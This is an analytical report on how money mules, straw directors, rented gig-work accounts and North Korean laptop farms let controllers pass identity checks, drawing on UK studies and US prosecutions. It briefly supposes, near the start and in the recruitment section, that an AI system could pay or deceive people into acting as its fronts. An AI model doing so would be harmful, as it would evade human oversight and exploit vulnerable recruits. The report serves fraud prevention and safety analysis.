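# Money mules, straw owners and rented identities as fronts that pass identity checks

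## What an identity check proves and what it leaves open

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty of banks and some other firms to identify a customer, verify the identity and monitor the relationship afterwards. Company registries and online platforms run similar checks. Criminals sometimes try to defeat a check with false papers, but they can also find a real person who will pass it. This person, called a front, has an account, company or asset in their verified name, while someone else, the controller, decides what happens to it. The best-known fronts are money mules, whose accounts receive and pass on money for others. The UK government's *Money mule and financial exploitation action plan* (2024) reports that British banks identified over 39,000 accounts that behaved like mule accounts in 2022, and cites a National Crime Agency estimate that mules launder more than £10 billion a year in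 the UK. An AI system cannot pass a KYC check in its own name, but it could pay or deceive a person who can, so past cases of human fronts are also relevant to AI safety.

### From the application to the monitoring

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that coordinates rules against money laundering. FATF (2012) has amended its Recommendations many times, most recently in June 2026, and each country turns them into its own law. Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, the legal term for most of what banks call KYC. It requires a bank to identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources. The bank must also identify any beneficial owner (the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer or asset), understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep the relationship under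 review.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 sets out these duties in enough detail to follow an account opening clause by clause. The Regulation is in force, but banks do not have to apply it yet. It will cover new customers from July 2027, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*. The technical standards that fill in the details were still out for consultation in spring 2026. Until the Regulation applies, banks in the member states follow national laws built on older EU directives with much the same structure.

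Someone who applies for an account gives the bank all their names, their place and full date of birth, nationality, usual address, and a national identification or tax number where one exists. The bank must then verify these details. Under the Regulation, the applicant can either submit a passport or other identity document, which the bank supplements where relevant with information from independent sources, or use an electronic identity that meets the EU's "substantial" or "high" level of assurance. When someone applies on a phone, the bank often also asks for a live picture or short video of their face. Software compares the face with the document's photograph and looks for signs of a mask, a replayed recording or a deepfake. The bank normally completes verification before the customer can move any money, but in low-risk cases it may do so up to 60 days after the relationship begins.

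An identity check can leave open whom the customer is acting for. If a customer transacts "on behalf of or for the benefit of" other people, the bank must identify those people and verify their identities. In practice this duty takes effect only once the bank has some sign that another person is behind the customer, and the bank usually gets that sign by asking. The Regulation lets the bank verify such a person just as it verifies a customer, or by taking "reasonable measures" to obtain the information from the customer or other reliable sources. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has drafted a list of what those measures must include for beneficial owners, and consulting public registers is one of the options (*Article 10 Reasonable measures for verification of the beneficial owner*, 2026). A register can confirm the details of someone the customer has named, but it is much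 less help when nobody has named the person.

The bank must also understand the purpose of the account. Where necessary, it asks about expected amounts, the source and destination of the money, and the customer's occupation. It combines the answers with other risk factors into a risk rating, which it uses to decide how much checking to do. High-risk customers get enhanced due diligence. For low-risk customers, the bank may collect less information about the purpose of the account, or infer it from the kind of transactions that follow. In February 2025, FATF revised its international standard so that countries must allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower. A plain current account for a young adult with a small income will often look lower-risk.

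Once the account is open, the bank compares its transactions with what it knows about the customer. Under the European Union's Regulation, it must update the customer's details at least every five years, or every year if the risk is high. It must also repeat its due diligence when it doubts that it is dealing with the customer or someone the customer has authorised. This clause comes closest to covering an account that has been secretly passed to someone else, but it applies only if the bank has noticed a reason for doubt. A bank that cannot complete its due diligence must end the relationship and consider reporting to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions.

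Firms differ in how much of this work they do when an account is opened. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how payment firms guard against mules. Its report, *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), says that some ran relatively few checks on new customers and relied on monitoring to catch problems later. Some did not even record a customer's salary or turnover, which leaves monitoring with little to compare payments against.

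### Existence, match and control

People tend to speak of a customer as "verified" or "not verified", as if there were one thing to verify. An approved application in fact invites three claims:

- **Existence:** this person exists. There is a real human being with this name, birth date and document number.
- **Match:** the applicant is this person. Whoever holds the phone or sits at the desk is the one whom the document describes.
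- **Control:** this person controls the account, and decides what happens to the money in it.

A genuine passport is good evidence that a person exists, because a state has registered them and issued the document. A face comparison is good evidence that the applicant is that person. Neither check is infallible, and forgers try to defeat both, but each gives the bank evidence beyond the applicant's word, such as a security feature, a chip, a database record or a face on camera.

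No authority issues an equivalent document for control, certifying that a person will make their own decisions about a current account. The bank mostly has the customer's own statement, given once when the account is opened. That statement may be a lie, or it may be true that day and false a week later, since control can pass to someone else at any time without changing the customer's name, face or passport.

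Banks do have indirect evidence. The FCA found firms taking on several customers who used the same device for no clear reason. It describes this as typical of mules, where the customer may have sold the account details to a "mule herder", who now controls the account. Banks also have reason to ask questions when several customers share an address, when an address belongs to a mail-forwarding service, or when nobody activates a bank card, since activation helps confirm that the customer lives at the address on the application. None of these signs is conclusive, and the FCA acknowledges that members of one household may share a device for good reasons.

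Evidence of this sort concerns who operates the account, but the person who controls it is the one who decides how it is used. The UK government's plan describes mules who hand their accounts over to criminals and mules who move the money themselves on a criminal's behalf. Mules who move the money themselves log in from their usual phone with the right password, and they would pass even if the bank demanded a new face scan for every payment. Repeated scans would make it harder for someone who has bought a login to use the account, because they would need the holder's face each time, but the scans would still show only that the holder was present.

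In an invented case, a second-year student opens a current account on her phone. She photographs her own genuine passport and turns her head for the camera as the app directs. She gives her real address, lists her occupation as "student", and says she expects about €700 a month from her parents and a café job. She answers no when asked whether she is acting for anyone else. The bank rates her low risk and approves the account. Ten days later, an acquaintance offers her €200 to let him use the account, and she gives him the login and the card.

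Every check at the opening passed because what it tested was true. The passport was real, the face was hers, and a search of fraud databases found nothing because she had done nothing. Her answer about acting for someone else was also honest if the acquaintance had not yet approached her. If he had, it was a lie, but the bank had no document that contradicted it. The bank's next real chance to detect a problem comes when a new device logs in or when payments arrive that do not fit €700 a month. By then the work has passed from identity verification to transaction monitoring.

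### Kinds of front, and what they know

The student is a *money mule*, a front whose financial account receives and passes on money for others, usually the proceeds of crime. Her account is also a *rented account*, one that its real holder opens, gets verified, and then lends, rents or sells to another user. Rented accounts can be with banks, delivery apps or freelance marketplaces. A *straw director* is registered as a company's director but does not run the company and follows someone else's instructions. A *straw owner* is the registered owner of shares, property or other assets that someone else paid for and controls. One person can be several of these at once. For example, a straw director who opens the company's bank account and lets criminal money through it on instruction is in effect also a mule.

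Straw directors and straw owners should be distinguished from nominees, who hold a post or shares for another person and may do so lawfully and openly. The European Union's Regulation requires a bank to record the names of a corporate customer's nominee directors and shareholders, along with their status as nominees. This works when the company discloses the arrangement, but a straw director is useful to a controller because nobody discloses it. If a bank doubts that the named owners are the real ones, the Regulation requires it to record that it has found no beneficial owner and to identify the company's senior managers instead. If the company also has a straw director, the bank may then identify another front. Banks must also report differences between their own findings and the central register of beneficial owners, normally within 14 days, but a straw owner named in both produces no difference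 to report. Where registries verify company directors' identities, the check can likewise confirm who a director is without revealing who gives the orders.

Many fronts also have a *recruiter* behind them, who finds and directs mules. The UK government uses "herders", "controllers" and "recruiters" for the same people, but recruiters are worth distinguishing from controllers because a recruiter is often a middleman who answers to a controller.

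Fronts differ in how much they know. Barclays' *How to protect yourself against the wave of scams* (2024) sorts mules into three groups. Complicit mules open accounts intending to receive illegal funds. Witting mules suspect that something is wrong but carry on because they need the money. More generally, a witting front ignores clear warnings. Unwitting mules are unaware of the crime. The UK government's *Lived experiences of money muling* uses the same three terms, but its researchers interviewed only unwitting mules, so it offers little insight into the other two groups. A fourth kind, the *unknowing* front, does not know that the account is in use at all. An example would be someone who unknowingly opens an account by completing a face scan they believe is part of a job application.

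Sources label mules differently. The FCA divides them into only two groups, and it uses "unknowingly involved" for people who believe they are working for a legitimate company or helping someone in need. These people are unwitting in this report's terms, because they know that money is passing through their accounts.

How much the applicant knows doesn't change the result of a document check or a face scan, but it does change what the bank can learn by asking questions. A complicit applicant lies about acting for someone else, and a skilled interviewer might notice. An unwitting applicant who thinks he has found a job processing payments may answer every question sincerely, so even a bank that could detect every lie might still approve him.

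### Forged, stolen and synthetic identities

Much of the industry's effort goes into fighting other kinds of fraud. A forged document may describe a person who doesn't exist. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a real identification number with a made-up name and birth date, so some of the data match database records even though no such person exists. With a stolen identity, the person is real but somebody else is applying. In an account takeover, the right person opened the account and an intruder later seized it.

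| Case | Does the named person exist? | Is the applicant that person? | Does that person control the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document in an invented name | No | No | No |
| Synthetic identity | No, though some of the data are real | No | No |
| Stolen identity | Yes | No | No |
| Account takeover | Yes | Yes, at the opening | No, an intruder has shut the holder out |
| Front | Yes | Yes | No, the controller decides |

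These categories are not always easy to separate. The UK government counts people whose names criminals use to open accounts with stolen documents among those who may become involved in laundering unknowingly. By the table's categories, they are victims of stolen identity rather than fronts, because someone else applied and a good enough face comparison could have exposed the impostor. Account takeover is the case most similar to a rented account, and the two can look identical to the bank, with a new device, a new location and a new pattern of payments. Unlike a takeover victim, who has strong reason to call the bank, the student has taken €200 and has strong reason to keep quiet. If the bank calls her, she can confirm that the payments are hers.

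Better detection of forged documents and deepfakes is valuable against forged, synthetic and stolen identities. It does not touch the student's case, and a little arithmetic shows why. Passing a check changes the odds that an applicant is a fraudster by the ratio

P(pass | fraudster) / P(pass | honest customer).

Suppose, for illustration, that honest customers pass a face check 98% of the time and impostors with deepfakes pass 10% of the time. A pass then cuts the odds that the applicant is an impostor roughly tenfold. If a better detector lets only 1% of impostors through, a pass cuts those odds nearly a hundredfold. But the student passes 98% of the time with either detector, just as her classmates do, so the bank learns nothing from her pass about who will control the account.

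## How people are recruited to lend their bank accounts

The most detailed recent evidence on how people become mules comes from Britain. The Home office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey and interview people who had been mules, and the UK government published the results as *Lived experiences of money muling* in July 2026. Mules are hard to study because some fear prosecution and others don't know that what they did is called money muling, so how to interpret the findings depends heavily on how the researchers found participants.

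### How the Home Office study found its mules

The researchers invited 150,000 members of an online research panel and advertised on social media. They screened people by asking whether they would consider, or had ever considered, moving money for someone they knew in return for a fee, taking a work-from-home job whose only requirement was a UK bank account, or giving an organisation access to their account for £500 plus commission. Only those who said yes to at least one could take the survey. In two waves between December 2024 and May 2025, 208 people completed it, and 99 of them reported muling in the past five years. The researchers also interviewed nine people who had unwittingly acted as mules and eleven professionals from police forces, support organisations and banks.

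The 99 out of 208 cannot be used to estimate how common muling is, because the screening removed everyone who would never consider it. The 99 also cannot be treated as representative of mules in general, because nobody knows the make-up of that population well enough to check a sample against it. Participation was voluntary, and Ipsos' *Financial exploitation research Information sheet* (2024) told people at the outset that the subject was a financial crime known as "money muling", which gave anyone with something to hide a good reason not to take part. For the interviews, the researchers excluded people who were still muling or facing prosecution, which probably removed more knowing mules than unwitting ones.

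Another weakness is the survey's wording, which counted respondents as mules if they had passed on money as a favour to a friend for no reward, without establishing whether the money came from crime. Some of those favours were presumably innocent. Including them could have inflated one of the main findings, that 80% of muling activities (201 of the 251 that the 99 mules described) began with a request from a friend, partner or relative, including people the mule knew only online. But excluding all 66 unpaid favours would still leave the share at 73% (135 of 185), even if every one of them came from a friend, partner or relative.

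### The approach and the story

The first contact came by email in 29% of the activities, by text or messaging app in 24%, and by word of mouth in 18%. Social media posts and direct messages together made up 17%. The professionals the researchers interviewed tended to think of social media as the main route, perhaps because they can see public adverts there but can't see a friend's request on WhatsApp.

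Recruiters gave the interviewed mules fairly ordinary reasons. Several said they had a problem with their own bank account and needed to borrow someone else's. A colleague told this to Andrea, a legal adviser (the names are the study's pseudonyms), and she passed on £300,000 for him in a single transaction. She turned down the payment he offered because she thought she was doing him a favour. Other mules believed they had found work. Linda received a contract for a translation job within days of a phone interview. She translated real articles, and part of the job was to receive clients' payments and forward them to her manager. The payments were only £50 to £60 each, which seemed about right for the work.

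These people did some checking, but of the wrong thing. Linda had never been a contractor, so she researched how contractors get paid, and the arrangement looked plausible. Another interviewee looked into the company and found no sign of fraud, because the recruiters had cloned a legitimate firm's website. Mules who were asked by a friend hardly checked at all, because they trusted the friend instead of judging the transaction.

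Financial stress may make people easier to recruit. Of the surveyed mules, 51% reported severe financial stress in the past five years, against 34% of respondents who were willing to mule but had not done so. The gap was larger for having been a victim of fraud (60% against 38%). Both groups had passed the same screening question, which makes the comparison useful, but it doesn't show whether the stress or fraud came before the muling. Losing an account through muling may well lead to financial stress, and some mules are also defrauded by their recruiters.

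A much larger dataset shows the same pattern. In a 2024 white paper for the anti-fraud group We Fight Fraud, Kingston, Cooper and colleagues combined six interviews with an analysis by the credit-data firm Experian of 72,000 accounts that banks had identified as mule accounts over six years. Almost two-thirds of the holders were in the three lowest income deciles, with less than £22,000 a year, and about 70% were under 40. The data cover only mules whom banks caught, so if banks look harder at young customers with little money, the figures will partly reflect that.

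Many people also don't know that muling is illegal. In March 2024, Ipsos showed 2,233 UK adults and older teenagers three invented cases. In one, a woman gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission, and only 37% of respondents recognised this as illegal. In another, a man passes on money for someone he met online, and 61% recognised this as illegal. Only 18% of all respondents, and 12% of 16- to 24-year-olds, got all three right. Ipsos drew the respondents from a panel that anyone can join and weighted them to match the population. The figures are therefore better evidence about the public than the mule survey is, though they leave out people who are not online.

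### Moving the money or giving up the account

Judging by the survey's percentages, mules kept control of the account and moved the money themselves in about two-thirds of the activities, and handed over their login or card in the other third.

A friend offered Claire, who had two children and several part-time jobs, quick money for little effort and put her in touch with a third person. Within hours of giving her bank details, she received about £15,000, which she forwarded herself while this person stayed on the phone. Harry, who had left school without qualifications, answered a Snapchat post by a rapper he had followed for years. The rapper's supposed friend had him open a new bank account and share access to it. Harry then watched money come in and go out until the recruiter blocked him.

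The controller needs Claire's cooperation for every payment but needed Harry's only once. Mules who make the transfers themselves also have a chance to back out that Harry did not have. Josh, who thought he had a job distributing goods, got as far as filling in the transfer form at a post office before his parents talked him out of it. Some mules give up more than a personal account. One of the young men whom Kingston and colleagues interviewed registered a company he knew nothing about running, opened a business account for it, and sold the account details to a money launderer.

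In about three-quarters of the surveyed activities, the mule used an existing personal bank account. The bank had usually checked the mule's identity before any recruiter appeared, so a better check when the account was opened would not have helped.

American prosecutors have described recruiters who arranged the account openings themselves. According to the Bronx District Attorney's *8 Reputed “Shiesty 66” Gangmembers/Associates Sentenced in Massive Fraud* (2026), a New York crew stole more than $10 million between April 2022 and September 2023, mostly with stolen and altered cheques. Its members sometimes recruited homeless people and people with substance abuse problems, and went with them into banks to open accounts. Prosecutors say that one defendant coerced a woman into opening an account with a fraudulent cheque, then drove off with her children in the back seat when the bank caught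 her. Pape (2026), in *How a $10M check-fraud ring in Bronx exploited the homeless*, observed that the controls the crew beat were mostly checks by staff at the branch counter. Staff can see a companion at the counter, and might have wondered who was in charge.

All eight defendants pleaded guilty, but to different offences, and one only to a weapons charge, so the pleas do not confirm everything the prosecutors alleged. The crew also used forged papers to impersonate people, and the Bronx District Attorney does not say how much of the $10 million passed through genuine account holders.

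The crew also recruited people on social media to lend their debit cards, then paid a bad cheque into the account and withdrew the money. It gave the cardholder a share and told them to report the card stolen. Someone who willingly lends an account can therefore behave just like the victim of an account takeover, and the bank can't tell the two apart from a worried call alone.

WFTV's *19 plead guilty in statewide bank fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes a similar scheme in Florida, in which recruits supplied debit cards and online banking credentials. A case in St Louis resembles the Bronx one, but the recruits allegedly carried forged identity documents, which a better document check could have exposed. Prosecutors allege that two men gave homeless recruits housing and clothing and coached them before taking them to banks, according to STL.News' *Eight Charged in $3.4M St. Louis Check Scheme*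 (2026). The defendants have pleaded not guilty.

### Pressure to continue, and the way out

Recruiters often contacted mules every day until the first transfer was done, and the mules said this left them no time to think. Adam, whom Kingston and colleagues interviewed, got a call at the same time every day and found that the routine made him trust the caller.

When a mule hesitated, recruiters usually began with reassurance. Kathryn believed she had a job in digital marketing. When she grew doubtful, her recruiter added her to a WhatsApp group of supposed colleagues, who told her they had been doing this for years. If reassurance failed, some recruiters tried guilt and then threats. One mule received a picture of their own passport and address. Applicants for a fake job routinely hand over such documents, so the recruiter already has something to threaten them with. When the recruiter was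 an abusive partner, the mule could not stop without leaving the relationship. Leanne cancelled a payment her partner had set up, and he raped her in retaliation.

The interviewees' involvement ended in several ways:

- **The bank stepped in.** Harry got an email saying that his account would close, with no explanation. Andrea's bank froze hers for about a month.
- **The police made contact.** Andrea first learned that something was wrong from the freeze and from officers asking about fraud.
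- **The recruiter went quiet.** Claire and another interviewee, Suzanne, made the transfers they had agreed to and heard nothing more.
- **The mule lost trust.** Josh grew suspicious when money arrived but no goods did. Linda recognised her own job in the questions of the Home Office survey while she was filling it in.

Losing trust was often not enough to make the mules act, and several did so only after talking to a partner or parent. Those who then looked for help had trouble finding it. Linda couldn't reach her bank in the evening, and two advice services referred her elsewhere before the national fraud-reporting line told her to call the bank and the police.

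The mules described involvement that typically lasted less than a month. Of the 251 activities, 36% happened only once, and a single transfer gives a bank very little to notice. This suggests that recruiters do not always keep using a mule until a bank or the police intervene, although the police officers whom the researchers interviewed believed that they do. Kingston and colleagues heard of longer involvement, with recruitment and use together lasting weeks or months.

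Of the 99 surveyed mules, 30% reported no consequences at all. Another 13% said their bank had closed their account, 8% said the police had spoken to them without arresting or charging them, and 3% said the police had arrested or charged them. These figures show that it is quite possible to lend an account without facing consequences, but they don't give a detection rate. The sample is self-selected, some of the 99 may have done nothing criminal, and people with the worst outcomes had the most reason not to answer.

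### What mules earn

The Home Office study's interviews give unusually specific figures on pay. Josh earned nothing because he backed out. The other eight fared as follows.

| Mule | What the mule did | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claire | Forwarded two or three sums of about £15,000 | £2,000 each time |
| Suzanne | Let £2,000 pass through her account for a friend | £500 |
| Linda | Forwarded small payments in a fake translation job | Promised £10 an hour and a 3% commission |
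| Rachel | Let a former colleague use her account for three transactions | Promised £200, received part of it |
| Leanne | Moved money for an abusive partner | Promised £50; he then stole from her |
| Harry | Opened an account and gave a recruiter access | Promised £1,000 to £2,000, received nothing |
| Andrea | Forwarded £300,000 for a colleague | Declined payment |
| Kathryn | Bought products with a fake employer's money, then put in her own | Lost about £40,000 |

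Suzanne kept a quarter of the money and Claire about 13%. Kingston and colleagues found that people who were paid at all got much less, between £25 and £250 per transaction. One man with impaired cognitive skills, who lived on benefits, sent four payments of £5,000 abroad for £25 to £30 each, or roughly half a percent. He then lost the bank account his benefits were paid into.

Fifteen interviews are too few to establish a going rate, and there may not be one. Pay seems to depend on the story the recruiter tells. Someone who believes the job is real expects a wage, but someone doing a friend a favour expects nothing, and about a quarter of the surveyed activities were unpaid by definition. Complicit mules, who know what the service is worth and could bargain over it, may well earn more, but they are almost absent from both studies.

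### Are mules the bottleneck?

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, argued in 2010 and again in 2012 that online fraud is limited by the supply of mules, not stolen passwords. A thief who can log in to a victim's account still has to send the money somewhere, and sending it to his own account would lead investigators to him. Criminals who are short of mules may hold far more stolen passwords than they can use. Kingston and colleagues quote the pair's 2010 conclusion that a small fall in the number of compromised accounts "will not reduce fraud at all".

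A simple model makes the logic clear. Let *L* be the number of stolen logins, *M* the number of mule accounts, and *n* the number of thefts that one mule account can absorb before the bank shuts it. Then

completed thefts = min(*L*, *n* × *M*).

Suppose criminals have 10,000 stolen logins and 500 mule accounts, and each account can receive the money from four thefts. They can then complete 2,000 thefts. Halving the number of mule accounts would cut that to 1,000, but halving the number of stolen logins would leave it unchanged. This holds as long as the mule accounts can handle fewer thefts in total than there are stolen logins, so the argument depends on whether mules really are in short supply.

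Recruiters approach a lot of people. Ipsos polled a random sample of 2,114 people in Great Britain in February 2024 and found that 10% of recent victims of fraud or cybercrime had been directly asked to take money into their account, against 4% of everyone else, so the rate for the whole public lies between the two. It seems to be higher among the young. Dutch research cited by Kingston and colleagues puts it at 10% of young people. In Ireland, almost half of young adults have been approached, according to The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026), which draws on data from the banks' anti-fraud programme FraudSMART. The rate was 57.5% among first-year students at a film screening at Lancaster University, though only about 45 people answered the questions. These surveys differ too much in age group and method to show whether approaches are becoming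 more common.

The number of people approached measures how much effort recruiters make. If they contact half of a country's young adults, it could mean either that recruits are plentiful or that nearly everyone refuses.

Evidence on people's willingness to lend their accounts would be more relevant, but it is more limited. The Irish Times reports that a "significant percentage" of 18- to 34-year-olds would consider letting others use their account. Cifas' *Fraud Behaviours 2025*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults by a fraud-prevention body, found that the share who call money muling "reasonable" rose from 5% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, though people who call it reasonable would not necessarily do it. We Fight Fraud tested behaviour as well as attitudes. It sent mock recruitment messages to 30 students, and 20 of them submitted the information requested, whereas 95% of surveyed students said they would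 refuse an approach from a social media contact. However, the exercise was small, and the organisation running it had made the anti-muling film under evaluation. Fellow students also helped to send the messages, and submitting some information is several steps short of lending an account.

Other evidence is indirect. If mules were very scarce, recruiters would probably pay them well and keep using them. But some mules got £25 for moving £5,000, and Suzanne's recruiter dropped her after a single transfer that her bank apparently never questioned. Both facts have other possible explanations. Deception keeps pay down however many mules are available, and a recruiter may stop using an account early because each further transfer adds to the risk. Suzanne's friend may even have been telling the truth about his client.

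Recruiters run interviews, write contracts, stage group chats and phone the same person every day for weeks. They would not do this much work if usable accounts were easy to get. Much of the work is conversation, which an AI system could take over.

The growth of fraud since 2010 does not settle the question either. The official crime survey, cited in RUSI's *Following the Fraud*, estimated 4.1 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in 2024. Kingston and colleagues say that in 2010 fraud was growing more slowly than expected, so the limit that Florêncio and Herley saw may have loosened. But the crime has also changed, because many fraudsters now persuade victims to send the money themselves. This requires no stolen password, although the money still has to go into somebody's account.

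My reading of this record would be easier to defend if anyone had measured *n*.

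## Rented work and platform accounts

A controller rents a bank account to have somewhere to send money, and a work account to earn money on a platform that would otherwise reject him because of his nationality, immigration status or address. The holder of a work account usually has to stay involved, while a mule like Harry has nothing more to do after sharing his bank login.

### What the holder still has to do

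Heiner, a researcher with the cybersecurity group Security Alliance, studied scripts, chats and identity documents from the online folders of North Korean IT workers. A recruiter approaches someone on a freelance site, a code-sharing site or a language-exchange forum and proposes working together. The recruit opens an account on a marketplace such as Upwork, or hands over an existing one. Upwork's identity check requires the recruit to hold an identity document next to their face. Remote-access software then lets the worker use the recruit's computer and internet connection from abroad. Clients pay the recruit, who keeps 20% and forwards the rest, mostly in cryptocurrency.

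The worker depends throughout on the recruit who holds the account. The holder has to keep the computer running and pass the money on, and only the holder can pass another face scan if the platform requires one. The holder can also keep a whole payment, since the worker can't realistically complain to Upwork. When a platform bans an account, recruiters often suggest that the holder get a relative to open the next one. Heiner found photographs of two brothers holding up their documents in what looks like the same room.

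Shared use of an account can leave traces. In July 2026 a group of governments listed some in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published by IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime. Several accounts may share one internet address, or one account may appear at several addresses within a short time. An account may stay logged in for unusually long or record more hours than one person could plausibly work. The name on the payout account may differ from the platform account holder's, or the bank details may keep changing.

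In the arrangement that Heiner describes, most of these traces disappear because the computer, the internet address and the payee all belong to the account holder. That leaves mainly the working pattern. Upwork blocked one Ukrainian recruit's account after the worker had kept it active for at least 19 hours. But the FBI warned in October 2026 that no single sign identifies these workers, because their habits resemble ordinary remote work. It also warned that blunt filters would screen out qualified applicants (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

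### The trade in European accounts for AI training

Outlier, part of the data company Scale AI, recruits people worldwide to write prompts and check answers for companies that build AI models. It pays them according to the country they live in, so a Kenyan who works through a Spanish account can earn Spanish rates. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts.

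The reporters, posing as a Spanish resident, first heard from "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted someone in Spain to open an Outlier account for him. He began the registration through a connection that appeared to be in Spain, but he needed a Spanish resident to receive the confirmation code and provide photo ID. The code arrived on the reporters' Spanish phone, and they stopped when Outlier asked for the ID.

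They then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. The reporters paid $100 and received nothing.

Finally, they posed as a Romanian account holder and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya replied. One said a Canadian account holder was giving him 50%. Another, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he could not work out why.

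The investigation is good evidence that people openly offer and seek these accounts, but weaker evidence of how many are in use. The reporters saw screenshots of work on other people's accounts but never obtained a working account themselves. Felix's claim that he prepared ten accounts a day was a sales pitch. The complaint about 40 blocked accounts seems more credible, because it did little to promote the man's services, but it doesn't show how many accounts Outlier missed. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also monitors behaviour. It did not answer directly when asked whether the people who sign up do the work themselves.

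The two kinds of deal also differ in who has control. Felix wanted to run an account in a stranger's name, which would have made the stranger a front. An account holder who advertises for workers can replace them and keeps at least half the pay, so he is more like an employer with a hidden employee.

Some people rent out accounts without a criminal controller, but the platform still doesn't know who is doing the work. A gig-work specialist told AlgorithmWatch that food couriers and Uber drivers rent out their accounts, especially to undocumented migrants, and that friends sometimes lend them for free.

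### When a verified account cost four dollars

People were paying others to get past account checks long before platforms asked to see users' faces. In *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs posted on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com between February 2004 and April 2011 and trained software to sort them. The software classed 3,120 as requests for verified accounts, usually ones tied to a working phone number. Two-thirds of these requests were for accounts on Craigslist, the classified-advertising site.

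Craigslist began requiring phone verification for some adverts in March 2008, and demand for verified accounts then rose sharply. Buyers were offering about $4 per account by the end of that year and mostly $2 to $3 in 2010. When the researchers advertised for such accounts, they got four priced bids, between $3 and $6. Phone-verified Gmail accounts sold for about 25 cents. The researchers used the price to measure the check's value, since it is roughly what the check costs an abuser per account. Their price data are rough, because software could extract a price from only about a tenth of the posts, and the final price may have differed.

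A phone check shows only that someone can receive messages at a number, so one supplier with many numbers could produce accounts in bulk, hand over the passwords and move on. An identity document and a face scan tie the account to a particular person, who may be needed again. This helps explain why today's holders often take a share of the earnings instead of a few dollars. Freelancer.com required only a valid email address in 2011, but the two brothers in Heiner's report were holding up their documents for one of its checks. The older trade continues, and the workers Heiner monitored also used services that supply phone numbers for text-message codes.

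Stronger checks have made an account more expensive to obtain, but also more valuable to a controller, because clients trust a verified profile and may pay professional wages for work done through it.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea uses such profiles on a large scale. Sanctions shut it out of most legitimate trade, so it directs thousands of IT workers, many of them in China and Russia, to take remote jobs under other people's names and send their pay home. The schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to a US Treasury figure cited by the law firm Baker McKenzie. American court cases have documented these schemes better than any other use of fronts on work platforms.

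An American employer usually sends a new remote employee a laptop, so the worker needs an American address where someone will receive it. Christina Chapman turned her home in Arizona into a "laptop farm", with a note on each computer naming its company and identity. Fortune (2025) reported that she installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she also shipped 49 devices abroad, forged payroll cheques, received wages in her own bank accounts and sent money overseas. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

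Kejia Wang ran a larger organisation from New Jersey. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes him as the American manager of at least five helpers, who together hosted hundreds of computers. He and one helper, Zhenxing Wang, set up companies with no staff or operations so that the workers seemed to be employed by an American business and employers had somewhere to send payment. Lyngaas's *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (2026) reports that members of the group used background-check firms to choose whose identities to steal. A researcher told Lyngaas that staffing agencies also unknowingly vouch for such workers, so an employer may be relying on an agency's mistaken check. Kejia Wang was sentenced to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to more than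 seven and a half. Eight others indicted with them were still at large in April 2026.

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent identities for use on freelance platforms. He managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* (2026), and his clients got work at 40 American companies. He also paid people in three states to host computers. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

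The table compares the cases with the clearest figures. The figures for Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who ran separate laptop farms, come from ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms*. The Ohio figures are allegations from the indictment that Otto covered.

| Case | Period | Employers | Identities | Pay or revenue | Helpers' known earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
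| Chapman | Several years; search in October 2023 | 311 | 68, stolen | Over $17 million | $176,850 |
| Wang and Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | At least 80, stolen | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six people |
| Knoot and Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | Nearly 70 | Stolen and false | Over $1.2 million | $89,000 (Prince) |
| Minh Vong | 2021 to 2024 | At least 13 | His own | Over $970,000 | A share of the wages |
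| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | September 2019 to November 2022 (Travis) | Several | Their own | About $1.28 million | $51,397, $4,500 and $3,450 |
| Ohio indictment | 2019 to 2025 | Over 70 | Stolen and fabricated, at least one lent | About $3 million | Not established |

Together these cases account for about $28 million over several years. If the Treasury's estimate for 2024 is even roughly right, prosecutors have documented only a small part of the activity. These cases are probably also unrepresentative, since an American with laptops at home is much easier to charge than a worker in China.

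### Identities lent and identities stolen

In most of the large cases, the people named on the payroll were victims who had not agreed to the use of their identities. Chapman and the Wangs were fronts in that they supplied addresses, bank accounts and companies, but the employees' identities belonged to the victims.

Minh Vong got a job under his own identity and let a man in Shenyang, China, do the work with his login. In March 2023 he showed his genuine driving licence and US passport in an online interview with the head of a Virginia technology company. He was a US citizen, as the job required, but he falsely claimed on his CV to have a degree and 16 years of software experience. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* (2025), Vong knew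 that the man was in China, and the man's messages suggest that he was North Korean. A better passport check would not have caught Vong because his documents were genuine, but a harder technical interview might have.

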